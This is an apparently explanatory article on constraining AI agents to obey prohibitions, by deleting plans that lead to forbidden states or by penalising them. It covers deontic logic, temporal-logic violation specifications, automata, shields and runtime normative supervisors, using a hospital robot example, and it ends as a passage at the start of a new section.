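# Enforcing prohibitions on AI agents by removing or penalising plans that lead to forbidden states

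## Background: how an agent chooses, and what it means to forbid something

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a delivery robot, a trading program or a language model that operates software, that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Many agents choose by expected value, meaning they estimate how well each option will turn out on average and take the best one. A prohibition, by contrast, rules out an action or an outcome however much the agent would gain by it. A designer can add a prohibition to such an agent in two main ways. The first is to delete the plans that lead to the forbidden outcome, so the agent cannot pick them. The second is to lower the value of that outcome, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

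### A delivery robot with four choices

Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies from a dock to a laboratory. It must not enter a certain ward without permission, which it does not have today. It has four choices for each trip.

| Choice | What happens | Reward | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | The robot cuts through the ward | 10 | 100% |
| Route B | The robot passes the ward door, where people may push it in | 8 | 5% |
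| Route C | The robot goes round the outside of the building | 5 | 0.1% |
| Stay | The robot remains in the dock | 0 | 0% |

The reward is a number the designer assigns to measure success at the task. Here it measures only the delivery, so Route B earns 8 whether or not somebody pushes the robot through the door.

The usual mathematical model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, defines it by four components:

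- a set of states, S, where a state describes the world at one moment as far as it matters to the agent's choices ("at the ward door");
- a function A that lists the actions available in each state ("drive on", "turn back");
- a function P that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function R that attaches a number to what the agent does.

At the ward door, the action "drive on" leads to the state "past the door" with probability 0.95 and to "in the ward" with probability 0.05. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is called the Markov property.

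A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent could carry out, such as leaving the dock, driving down the main corridor and continuing past the ward door. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. If something goes wrong and the robot ends up inside the ward, a policy still gives it an action, but the plan for Route B does not.

To compare options, the agent adds up the rewards it expects to collect. The expected value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy from then on, is

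Q(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1 now. The robot's trips are short, so γ can be 1, and the rewards in the table can serve as the expected totals for whole trips. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. In reinforcement learning, the method Alcaraz uses, the agent starts without knowing these values and estimates them by trial and error.

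Without intervention, the robot takes Route A on every trip and breaks the hospital's rule each time. Its calculation is correct, but its rewards don't reflect the rule.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Norms can be legal, like traffic law, or social, like queuing, or ethical, like fairness in automated decisions. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, writes **O**p for "p is obligatory", **F**p for "p is forbidden" and **P**p for "p is permitted". The three are interdefinable, and Alcaraz gives the standard equivalences (the sign ¬ means "not"):

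- **F**p ↔ **O**¬p: to forbid something is to oblige the agent to avoid it.
- **P**p ↔ ¬**O**¬p: something is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it.

Forbidding a robot to be in the ward and obliging it to stay out are the same norm, so the choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of convenience. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses prohibitions for effects agents must avoid at all times and obligations for goals they must achieve, but notes that either form can express the other.

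The hospital's rule also has a condition, written after a bar: **F**(in the ward | no permission). Once a nurse gives permission, the ward is no longer off limits, so a robot that tracks only its position cannot tell whether it is complying. Alcaraz handles this with a labelled Markov decision process, which adds a labelling function that specifies which facts, such as "in the ward" or "has permission", hold in each state. A forbidden state is one that violates the prohibition, here any state labelled "in the ward" but not "has permission".

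A prohibition can target an action or a state, and the first kind is easier to obey. The robot can be certain of complying with "Do not take Route A", but if it takes Route B, its compliance with "Do not be in the ward without permission" depends partly on the people in the corridor. Trevor Bench-Capon notes in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* (2014) that rule-makers usually want to prevent a state and yet forbid an action. He thinks this is mainly because nobody knows in advance whether a given action will produce the unwanted state, so the rule has to cover every action that could. The extended version, *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, adds the example of "Keep off the grass" signs, which forbid everyone from walking on the grass even though one walker does no harm. The same reasoning applied to the ward would forbid Routes B and C along with Route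 A.

### Three ways to change what an agent does

Bench-Capon distinguishes three ways to bring behaviour into line with a norm, taken from Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). In her example, two machine-gunners must delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive. If both stay, they hold the position but may not survive. If one runs, he escapes unharmed, and the other delays the enemy for long enough but dies. If both run, the enemy wins and captures them. Each gunner is better off running whatever his comrade does, but the army needs at least one of them to stay.

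The army could chain the gunners to their guns, which removes the option of running away. It could shoot deserters, which leaves running possible but changes the outcome. Or it could use training and regimental loyalty to change what the gunners want, so that they prefer death to dishonour.

Bench-Capon applies the same ideas to a more mechanical case. Two trains circle in opposite directions on tracks that share one narrow tunnel. Each train can be away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, which makes nine joint states. The trains crash in the state where both are inside. Suppose the norm is that the eastbound train may enter only while the westbound train is away, and neither train may stop in the tunnel. A designer can express this norm by deleting the forbidden moves from the diagram of possible moves. No route then leads to the crash state, and a model checker, a program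 that examines every reachable state, can confirm this.

A sanction leaves all the moves in place but enlarges the diagram, which must now include somebody to impose the fine and states in which the train has paid it. Changing preferences adds a reason for choosing some moves over others, such as a value called Compliance that a train promotes by obeying, without adding any states.

Sanctions also differ in purpose. A library fine may suit both the library and the reader, in which case it is effectively a fee. A parking fine may satisfy only the authority that collects it. No fine makes up for a train crash, so the sanction in that case has to deter, and it must be large enough to allow for violators who are not caught. Bench-Capon points out that if drivers think they have a 50% chance of being caught, the fine may have to double to keep the same expected cost.

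The designer's first method, **removal**, is the first of these three ways. The designer deletes actions, plans or policies from the agent's options, which is also commonly called a hard constraint. The second method, a **penalty**, is an amount subtracted from the agent's value when it violates a norm, and it covers most of the other two ways. A fine imposed from outside changes the outcome, while a penalty that the designer writes into the reward function changes the agent's preferences over outcomes that stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the built-in kind, giving the agent a second reward function, alongside the one for the task, that assigns a punishment whenever it violates the norms.

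For an agent that maximises expected value, both kinds enter the calculation in the same way:

expected value = reward − penalty × probability of incurring it.

If every violation carries a penalty of 10, Route A is worth 10 − 10 = 0, Route B is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 and Route C is worth 5 − 0.01 = 4.99. The robot now takes Route B. Deleting Route A from its list of options would have had the same effect.

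The two kinds of penalty differ in who can apply them and what triggers them. Only someone with access to the robot's reward function can build a penalty into it. A hospital that buys a sealed product has to lock the ward door or fine the supplier, and a fine works only if somebody notices the violation. A built-in penalty works even if nobody notices, but it needs a labelling function that recognises the violation when it happens.

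Like fines, rewards for compliance change the outcome of an action, and often they are penalties described differently. In Bench-Capon's example, a $100 passport fee with a 10% discount for applying early is the same as a $90 fee with a $10 surcharge for applying late.

### Making a violation impossible, or possible but costly

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents share an environment, have their own terms for this distinction. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum call it regimentation when the system makes violations impossible, and enforcement when the system allows violations and reacts to them. Their example is chess. A chess program accepts only legal moves, so nobody can move a rook like a bishop. A player at a physical board can make that move, and a referee has to notice it and order the player to take it back.

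Having a referee requires more than the rules of chess. The tournament also needs a rule that somebody checks the board and a rule for what happens after an illegal move. The referee can break either of these, so the tournament may need a committee to watch the referee. Grossi and colleagues observe that this chain ends only at a level where the system makes violations impossible or where nobody punishes them. They expect most institutions to combine the two approaches, regimenting a few norms (making them impossible to break) and policing the others.

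Bench-Capon uses "enforcement" to mean removing actions, which is nearly the opposite of what Grossi and colleagues mean by it. Calling the two methods "removal" and "penalty" avoids this confusion, and "enforcement" can then cover both.

The same divide appears inside single agents. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) reviews a range of agent designs. The NoA architecture filters out every action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. A later extension of NoA marks such actions and lets the agent decide whether to take them. Another design, Nu-BDI, picks the plan that violates the norms least. Agents built on Markov decision processes, at the other end of the range, weigh the consequences of a violation against the chance that anyone will detect it.

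Designers can also combine the methods in one agent. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) models reinsurance decisions in which norms and regulations first determine which choices are feasible, and rewards then settle the trade-offs among them.

In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) distinguish regimentation from sanctions in terms of paths, the sequences of states that a system can pass through. Each norm has a set of paths that violate it. Regimentation makes those paths inaccessible, while a sanction leaves them accessible but attaches a penalty such as a fine.

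This definition is difficult to apply to the robot because the robot chooses plans, and one plan can lead to more than one path. Route B has two possible paths. On one the robot rolls past the door, and on the other somebody pushes it in. To remove only the second path, the hospital would have to change the building, for example by installing a door that stays locked until permission arrives. A designer who controls only the robot's choices must either delete Route B or accept both paths.

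Regimentation means making violations of a norm impossible. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes regimenting every action as often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for emergencies, such as when a driver has good reason to exceed the speed limit. Some researchers go further and hold that norms ought to be breakable. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), list among the strengths of norms that they "are not hard controls".

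Recent work applies the old distinction to agents built on language models. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study how to detect and penalise violations among competing language-model agents. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) would rather make violations "unavailable rather than unchosen", arguing in *Norms at a Price* that agents which learn norms from rewards treat those norms as prices.

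Both approaches can be judged by how often the agent still breaks the norm after enforcement (the residual violation rate) and how much reward it gives up. Suppose the robot makes 20 trips a day. If the designer deletes Route A, the robot takes Route B, its reward per trip falls from 10 to 8, and it still ends up in the ward about once a day. If the designer also deletes Route B, the reward falls to 5 and a violation happens about once in 50 days. Deleting Route C as well brings the rate to zero, but the robot then no longer leaves the dock.

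## Writing the prohibition so that a machine can check it

Removing plans and penalising them both require a test that a program can use to detect when the robot has broken the rule. "Do not enter the ward without permission" is clear enough for a nurse, but a program also needs the rule to specify what counts as being in the ward, whether the permission must come first and how long it lasts.

### Forbidding an action, a state or a sequence

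A prohibition can target an action (taking Route A), a state (being in the ward without permission), or a sequence of events (entering the ward before a nurse has given permission). A program can check for a forbidden action in the robot's commands and for a forbidden state in its present situation, but to check for a forbidden sequence it needs a record of earlier events.

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes two traffic rules that a program misapplies if it checks only states. The first requires drivers to stop at a red light. Stopping is an action, so the program detects the obligation but never its fulfilment, and it marks every state with a red light as forbidden. The program also misses violations of the rule against drinking at the wheel. The state "driving" is permitted, so the program does not flag a driver who opens a beer.

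One remedy is to describe an action by the change it causes, so that "stop" becomes a step from "driving" to "not driving". This fails when the change doesn't show whether the agent acted. Suppose a driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into their lane. The other car may keep coming after the horn sounds, or it may correct its course before the driver sounds it. In later work, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan attach labels to state-action pairs, so a rule can mention either the state or the action.

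As an example of a rule about sequences, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a sales system that must not ship a product until it has confirmed payment. The violation lies in the order of events, since neither an unpaid order nor a shipment breaks the rule on its own.

### Describing a violation in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a literature review, finds that this logic seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, although researchers still argue about whether it suits such rules. A formula in this logic is true or false of a trace, which lists the facts that hold at each step of a run. A short trace for the robot might be "at the dock", then "at the ward door, permission given", then "in the ward". The original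 logic applies to traces that never end, but a robot's trips do end, so designers often use a version for finite traces.

Two operators do most of the work:

- "Eventually p", written ♢p, is true of a trace if p holds at some step.
- "p until q", written p U q, is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

A violation specification is a formula that is true of exactly those traces on which the agent breaks the norm. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give general forms for the common types of norm. Applied to the robot, they look like this (∧ means "and"):

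| Type of norm | Example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional prohibition | Never be in the ward | ♢ ward |
| Conditional prohibition | Do not be in the ward without permission | ♢(¬permission ∧ ward) |
| Obligation to keep something up until a deadline | Once in the ward, drive slowly until you are out again | ♢(ward ∧ (¬out U ¬slow)) |
| Obligation to achieve something before a deadline | Once loaded with a blood sample, deliver it before the cold pack warms up | ♢(loaded ∧ (¬delivered U warm)) |

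The formula for driving slowly is true if the robot enters the ward and stops driving slowly before it leaves. The formula for the blood sample is true if the robot picks up the sample and the cold pack warms before the delivery. If the robot picks up the sample at step 3, the pack warms at step 8 and the robot delivers the sample at step 9, the violation occurs at step 8.

Alamdari and colleagues mention the rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. The rule has no deadline, so paying months later still complies, and a program monitoring the company can never report a violation while the company keeps operating. If the rule set a deadline of 30 days, the program could report an unpaid invoice as a violation on day 30.

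### An automaton that keeps track of permission

The conditional prohibition in the table treats permission as a fact that holds or fails at each step. Often the robot receives only a message, at one moment, that a nurse has granted permission. The rule then becomes "do not enter the ward unless permission was given earlier", and its violation specification is

¬permission U ward,

where "permission" is true only at the step when the message arrives. This is a version of the obligation to keep something up until a deadline. The robot must stay out of the ward from the start of the trip, and the arrival of permission ends the obligation.

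Software can convert any formula over finite traces into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, which moves from one to another according to the labels it receives at each step. The automaton for the ward rule has three states:

- **Not yet permitted.** The automaton starts here. If the robot is in the ward, the automaton moves to "violated". If the robot is elsewhere and permission arrives, it moves to "permitted". Otherwise it stays where it is.
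- **Permitted.** The rule is no longer in force, and the automaton stays here for the rest of the trip.
- **Violated.** The robot was in the ward before permission arrived.

The formula settles some details that the English sentence leaves open. Permission must arrive before the step when the robot enters, and it lasts for the whole trip. A hospital that wants permission to cover only a single visit must add another move, from "permitted" back to "not yet permitted" when the robot leaves the ward.

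The robot's designer then runs the automaton alongside the robot and treats their two states as one combined state. The position "at the ward door" splits into "at the ward door, not yet permitted" and "at the ward door, permitted". Driving into the ward violates the rule in the first state but not in the second, so the robot can learn a different action for each. In the definition that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use, the robot's half of the pair changes with the same probabilities as before, and the labels determine how the automaton's half changes. Whether a step violates the rule now depends only on the current pair, the action and its result. This restores the Markov property, so ordinary methods for finding a good policy work again.

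The automaton has no ordinary transition out of the "violated" state, so the same definition includes a reset to let it detect later violations. After a missed deadline, the automaton returns to its starting state. After a breach of an obligation to maintain a condition, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the obligation is still in force. A robot that spends five steps in the ward without permission therefore commits five violations.

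With the reset, the automaton ends each step in either "not yet permitted" or "permitted", so a building with 100 positions gives 200 pairs of position and state. Ten separate rules of this kind could multiply the number of positions by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use neural networks partly because a table with an entry for every combination of pair and action soon becomes too large.

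### Why the formula describes the violation and not the obligation

The logician Alan Ross Anderson introduced the idea of defining norms through their violation. In 1958 he proposed to reduce "p is obligatory" to "necessarily, if p is false, then V", where V marks a violation or the sanction that follows it. "The ward is forbidden" becomes "necessarily, if the robot is in the ward, then V", which expresses the rule through facts and a marker, without the words "obligatory" or "forbidden".

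Nickles and Rettinger (2009), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*, apply a similar reduction to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. They call an action forbidden if V holds after every possible outcome of it. A designer can then delete the action sequences that lead to V or lower the value of the states where V holds. However, this definition permits Route B because it leads into the ward only 5% of the time. A violation specification avoids this problem because it classifies what happened on a trace, whatever the robot chose.

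Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that writing the obligation itself in temporal logic, for instance as "the robot is always outside the ward", confuses what ought to happen with what will happen. If the robot enters the ward, that formula is false, but the norm still applies and the robot has broken it.

His main example is an invented Privacy Act with three rules:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
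- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it, but the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no right to collect the medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

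He then translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens", matching how logicians define permission as the absence of a prohibition. Part of the third rule becomes "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information". The company did collect personal information, so the condition is false and the formula is true. The other formulas are also true, so the company passes the test.

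Governatori concedes that this refutes only one translation, not temporal logic itself. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that nobody should have expected "permitted" to mean "will happen". They write one formula for runs that comply, one for runs that break the first rule but make up for it, and one for runs that violate the Act. The company's conduct fits the third formula, which covers any run where, at some step without a court order, the company collects medical information, or collects personal information that it does not later destroy.

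Governatori had anticipated this answer and considered it useless, because people must work out which runs are illegal before they can write the formulas. He is right that this work comes first, but that doesn't make the formulas wrong, and a program that monitors a robot needs only the result of the legal reasoning.

Neufeld's dissertation proves that no formula of linear temporal logic can express "obligatory". Suppose a formula meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it. Any trace that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

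The dissertation also automates part of the legal reasoning. The designer writes the norms in a deontic logic that can handle exceptions. A program goes through every combination of labels, works out which obligations apply and lists the combinations that violate any of them. In one example, a norm requires people to save electricity when a room is empty, and under another rule, switching the lights off counts as saving electricity. Of the four combinations of "lights on" and "empty", the program lists only the one where both are true. The number of combinations doubles with each label, so 20 labels give about a million, but the program needs to run only once, before training. The method handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. These are obligations that come into force because another norm has been violated.

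Most of this work specifies violations. A designer could instead specify compliance and reward it, but the robot could then earn reward all day without leaving the dock, because staying there complies with the ward rule.

### Where the specification comes from

Experts have encoded laws by hand for decades. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) traces the practice back to work on standardised legal drafting in 1978 and to a translation of statutes into the programming language Prolog in 1986. Much of the recent work is on traffic law, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys temporal-logic versions of the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention.

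*SanDRA* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, uses one of these rules: always, if another vehicle is ahead, keep a safe distance from it. The temporal part is short, and most of the work lies in defining "safe distance". The formula is

d = v²/2a − v₁²/2a₁ + vt,

where v and a are the car's speed and maximum braking, v₁ and a₁ are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second behind one travelling at 20 needs about 46 metres if both can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the reaction time is half a second. Somebody has to choose the values for braking and reaction time, and those choices affect who breaks the rule.

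Encoding law by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. Researchers have therefore turned to language models, which are now the most common tool for translating plain language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

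Published accuracy varies with the task:

- An earlier system based on GPT-4 translated traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).
- Horner and colleagues translated part of an Australian telecommunications code into deontic rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched the experts' encoding in full. The experts had written 52, so the model missed 16.
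- In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, sorted 443 rules from institutional policies into obligations, prohibitions and permissions with 86.9% accuracy. Its weak point was permissions. It classified 22 of 75 as obligations, mainly because "may" is ambiguous.

All of these models are small or more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. It is also uncertain which encodings should count as correct. Horner and colleagues report an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Every encoding is an interpretation, and only a court can say which one is authoritative. If a model scores 80% against one expert's version, some of the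 20% marked wrong may therefore be readings that another expert would accept.

The dangerous mistakes are formulas that run without errors but express the wrong rule. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on tax law, warns that a program can compile and still encode a different rule from the one in the statute. The cause is often the choice of abstractions, such as which facts to represent and how finely to divide them, rather than the logic. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a project on the European Union's data protection regulation in which most failures came from this choice.

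A hospital manager who reads "¬permission U ward" may not notice that it lets one permission cover the whole trip. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to help such readers by having the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) checks translations by a round trip between law and logic and repairs the stage that went wrong. It applies the method to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas.

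### Learning the rule from what people do

Some rules exist only in people's behaviour. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan build agents that infer such rules by watching others. Each agent assumes that everyone around it follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. If others repeatedly pass up something they would want, a prohibition is a likely explanation.

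The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a norm whenever the agent sees behaviour that the norm makes more likely. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 10% that trolleys may not go through the ward. It expects 95% of porters to go round the ward if the norm exists and 50% if it does not. After five porters have gone round, the probability is 73%, and after ten it is 99%. If the eleventh porter cuts through the ward, the probability falls to 87%.

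The study simulates agents in a world with apple trees and a river that needs cleaning. A typical prohibition forbids moving to a square if it contains apples and lies in somebody else's territory. A typical obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when more than 30% of the river is polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The agents can comply with a norm once its probability passes a threshold, and they need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error.

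The method has two weaknesses for a designer who wants a reliable prohibition. The agent can only learn norms from a set that somebody has supplied, so it will miss any rule outside that set. And the agent cannot easily distinguish a norm from a habit. If the porters avoid the ward because its floor is uneven, the robot will learn a rule that the hospital never made. It will also conclude that a real rule doesn't exist if all the porters ignore it.

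Alcaraz notes that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, or bring it back into force, can be even harder. His thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts those reasons from data.

### What the labelling function must supply

A violation specification uses symbols such as "ward" and "permission", and the labelling function must determine whether each symbol is true at every step. For the ward rule, it needs the robot's position, a definition of the ward's boundary that determines whether a robot halfway through the door is inside, and a way to check that permission really came from someone entitled to give it.

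Legal terms often need an extra rule that defines them by something a machine can check. No sensor detects "unsafe", but a designer can add a rule that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Philosophers and lawyers call this a constitutive norm because it defines a term instead of regulating conduct. Another example is the rule that switching the lights off counts as saving electricity.

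Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume that a labelling function exists and admit that this would be a strong assumption in many real settings. They suggest that a separate technique, such as object recognition from camera images, could provide the function.

For agents that work through text, one message may reveal only some of the facts. Alamdari and colleagues therefore let the labelling function use the whole history of inputs and outputs. They allow it to be built with classifiers, software tests, human feedback or language models. They prove that their monitoring program never reports a violation wrongly, provided the labelling function assigns every relevant label and no false ones.

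## Removing the plans that lead to a forbidden state

Once a program can identify which states break the rule, a designer can use it to take options away from the agent. The program can block single actions as the agent chooses them, such as "drive on" at the ward door. It can discard a whole plan, such as Route A, before the robot sets off. Or it can limit the robot's search for the best policy to those that follow the rule.

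All of this depends on predicting where an option leads, and the main difficulty is how far ahead the prediction has to go.

### Why a filter that looks one step ahead fails

The simplest filter blocks an action if its immediate result could be a forbidden state. Suppose a junction near the hospital's dock has two exits. One is the main corridor, which leads to the laboratory. The other is a corridor with a conveyor that the robot cannot stop or reverse, and it leads only to the ward.

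At the junction, the filter lets the robot enter the one-way corridor, because the corridor is not itself forbidden. Inside, the robot's only action is to ride on into the ward. The filter can remove that action, but the conveyor will carry the robot into the ward anyway.

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives a similar example with a self-driving car. The car follows its planned route to a private road it may not enter. If the street leading there is two-way, the car turns round and loses some time. If the street is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. Neufeld calls a state like this, in which every available action violates some norm, a normative deadlock.

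A filter that looked two steps ahead would keep the robot out of a very short corridor, but it would fail in the same way with a longer one.

### Working backwards from the forbidden states

The solution is to start from the forbidden states and work backwards:

1. Put all the forbidden states into a set, U.
2. Check every state outside U. If each of its actions has some chance of leading into U, however small, add that state to U.
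3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.
4. In every state outside U, delete each action that has some chance of leading into U.

In symbols, with F for the set of forbidden states, the first three steps are

The recursion starts with the set of forbidden states, U₀ = F. Each step adds every state s in which every available action has a nonzero probability of leading directly to a state already in the set, so Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {s : for every action a in A(s), P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s′ in Uₖ}.

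Suppose the one-way corridor is two squares long. The first pass adds the square next to the ward, because its only action leads into the ward. The second pass adds the other square. The third pass reaches the junction, where the main corridor offers a safe way out, so it adds nothing and the calculation stops. Step 4 then deletes "enter the one-way corridor" at the junction, two squares before the ward.

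Every state outside U keeps at least one action, because a state whose actions all risked leading into U would be in U itself. The remaining actions lead only to states outside U. A robot that starts outside U therefore never breaks the rule, provided the model includes every transition that can happen. The calculation also deletes no more than it must, since from any state inside U every policy has some chance of a violation. It always finishes, because each pass except the last adds at least one state to U. For a building with 100 positions, it takes at most 100 passes.

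The calculation depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are or what rewards they bring. If the rule depends on earlier events, the designer runs the calculation on the pairs of robot state and automaton state described in the previous section.

### Zero risk leaves the robot in the dock

Each of the robot's four choices is treated as a single action taken in the dock. At the start, U contains the state "in the ward without permission". Staying put never leads there, so the dock remains outside U. Routes A, B and C can all lead there, so step 4 deletes all three, treating Route C's 0.1% risk the same as Route A's 100%. The robot stays in the dock and earns nothing.

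Modelling the trip in smaller steps doesn't help. If the robot can turn back safely at the ward door, the door stays outside U and the calculation deletes only "drive on". The robot may then drive to the door and return, but it still cannot deliver anything.

Once the nurse's message grants permission, the automaton moves to "permitted", and no forbidden state is reachable from there. All three routes become available again, and the robot takes Route A. Without permission, a locked ward door would still make Route B available. With neither, the designer has to choose between an idle robot and some chance of a violation.

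### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that a program builds the shield from a temporal-logic formula before the agent starts to operate. The program combines the formula's automaton with a simplified model of the agent's environment, and treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or overrule an unsafe choice. Because the shield is in place from the start, it also protects the agent while the agent learns by trial and error.

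Jansen and colleagues (2020) developed a probabilistic version. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a certain number of steps, and blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available. A simpler variant sets a fixed limit on the risk of each action. If that limit is 1%, the robot can't take Routes A or B but can still take Route C.

A limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If each action independently carries a risk ε, the probability of at least one violation in n actions is

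1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Route C has a 0.1% chance of a violation per trip, which is well within the limit. The chance of at least one violation is about 2% over 20 trips and 63% over 1,000 trips, or 50 days of work.

The result also depends on how the designer divides the trip into actions. If a corridor has ten doors with a 0.5% risk at each, every "drive past" action is within the 1% limit, but the risk for the whole corridor is 4.9%. The limit blocks Route B, which has almost the same risk (5%), because the model treats that route as one action.

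Estimating risk over a longer period doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the usual estimate assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action. At the first door, the estimate for "drive past" is 0.5%, since the robot could turn back at the second. At the second door, the shield makes a new estimate, gets 0.5% again, and lets the robot continue. To limit the total risk, a designer needs a violation cap, which adds up the risk across the run.

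Both kinds of shield require a model of the surroundings. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, replace the model with demonstrations, and compare their method to learning a shield. Their agent watches others who follow the norms. In each state, it treats an action as obligatory if all of them take it, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if none do. In a simulated supermarket, for example, the agent may see shoppers take two different paths to the baskets. It then only has to learn which path is better, without trying anything that no shopper did.

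This works because the environment is assumed to be deterministic, meaning that every action has exactly one result, so a demonstrated action always leads to a state that a demonstrator also reached. If somebody pushes the robot into a room that no demonstrator entered, it has no permitted action.

### Checking each action while the agent runs

A shield built in advance is difficult to change when the rules change. The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues instead checks actions while the agent is running. At each step, the supervisor receives a description of the current state and a list of available actions. A theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions from rules, determines which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions from the list, and the agent takes the remaining action that its learned policy values most.

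This method was tested on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for extra points, but the test norm forbids eating them. Constitutive norms define what counts as eating a ghost. Moving north, for example, counts if an edible ghost could reach the same square on its next move. This definition is deliberately cautious, because the ghost may go elsewhere. The theorem prover took about a millisecond per step on average. A designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

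The supervisor's main weakness is that it looks only one step ahead, so Pac-Man can still walk into a trap. The authors prove that, with two ghosts in the maze, only two situations leave him without a permitted action: he is in a corner or a passage with a ghost on each side, or he is in a dead end with a ghost blocking the way out.

As a remedy, the authors add norms by hand that forbid Pac-Man from entering squares where he could be trapped. This is a manual version of the backward calculation, and it is easy to forbid too much. In one test they forbade the squares with power pellets, since ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. His win rate fell from about 91% to 13.9%. When they forbade whole regions around the power pellets, he won no games, because those regions also contained ordinary pellets that he needed to win.

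Part of the drop to 13.9% occurred because the supervisor was separate from the policy. The policy had learned to play without the new rule, so it kept recommending moves that the supervisor removed. Its second choice was sometimes to stand still, which could leave Pac-Man in place until a ghost caught him. A policy trained under the same restrictions would have learned another route. Neufeld's later paper reports that training the agent on the norms and then also running the supervisor improved its performance and reduced the number of situations in which a violation was unavoidable.

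### Discarding whole plans before the agent starts

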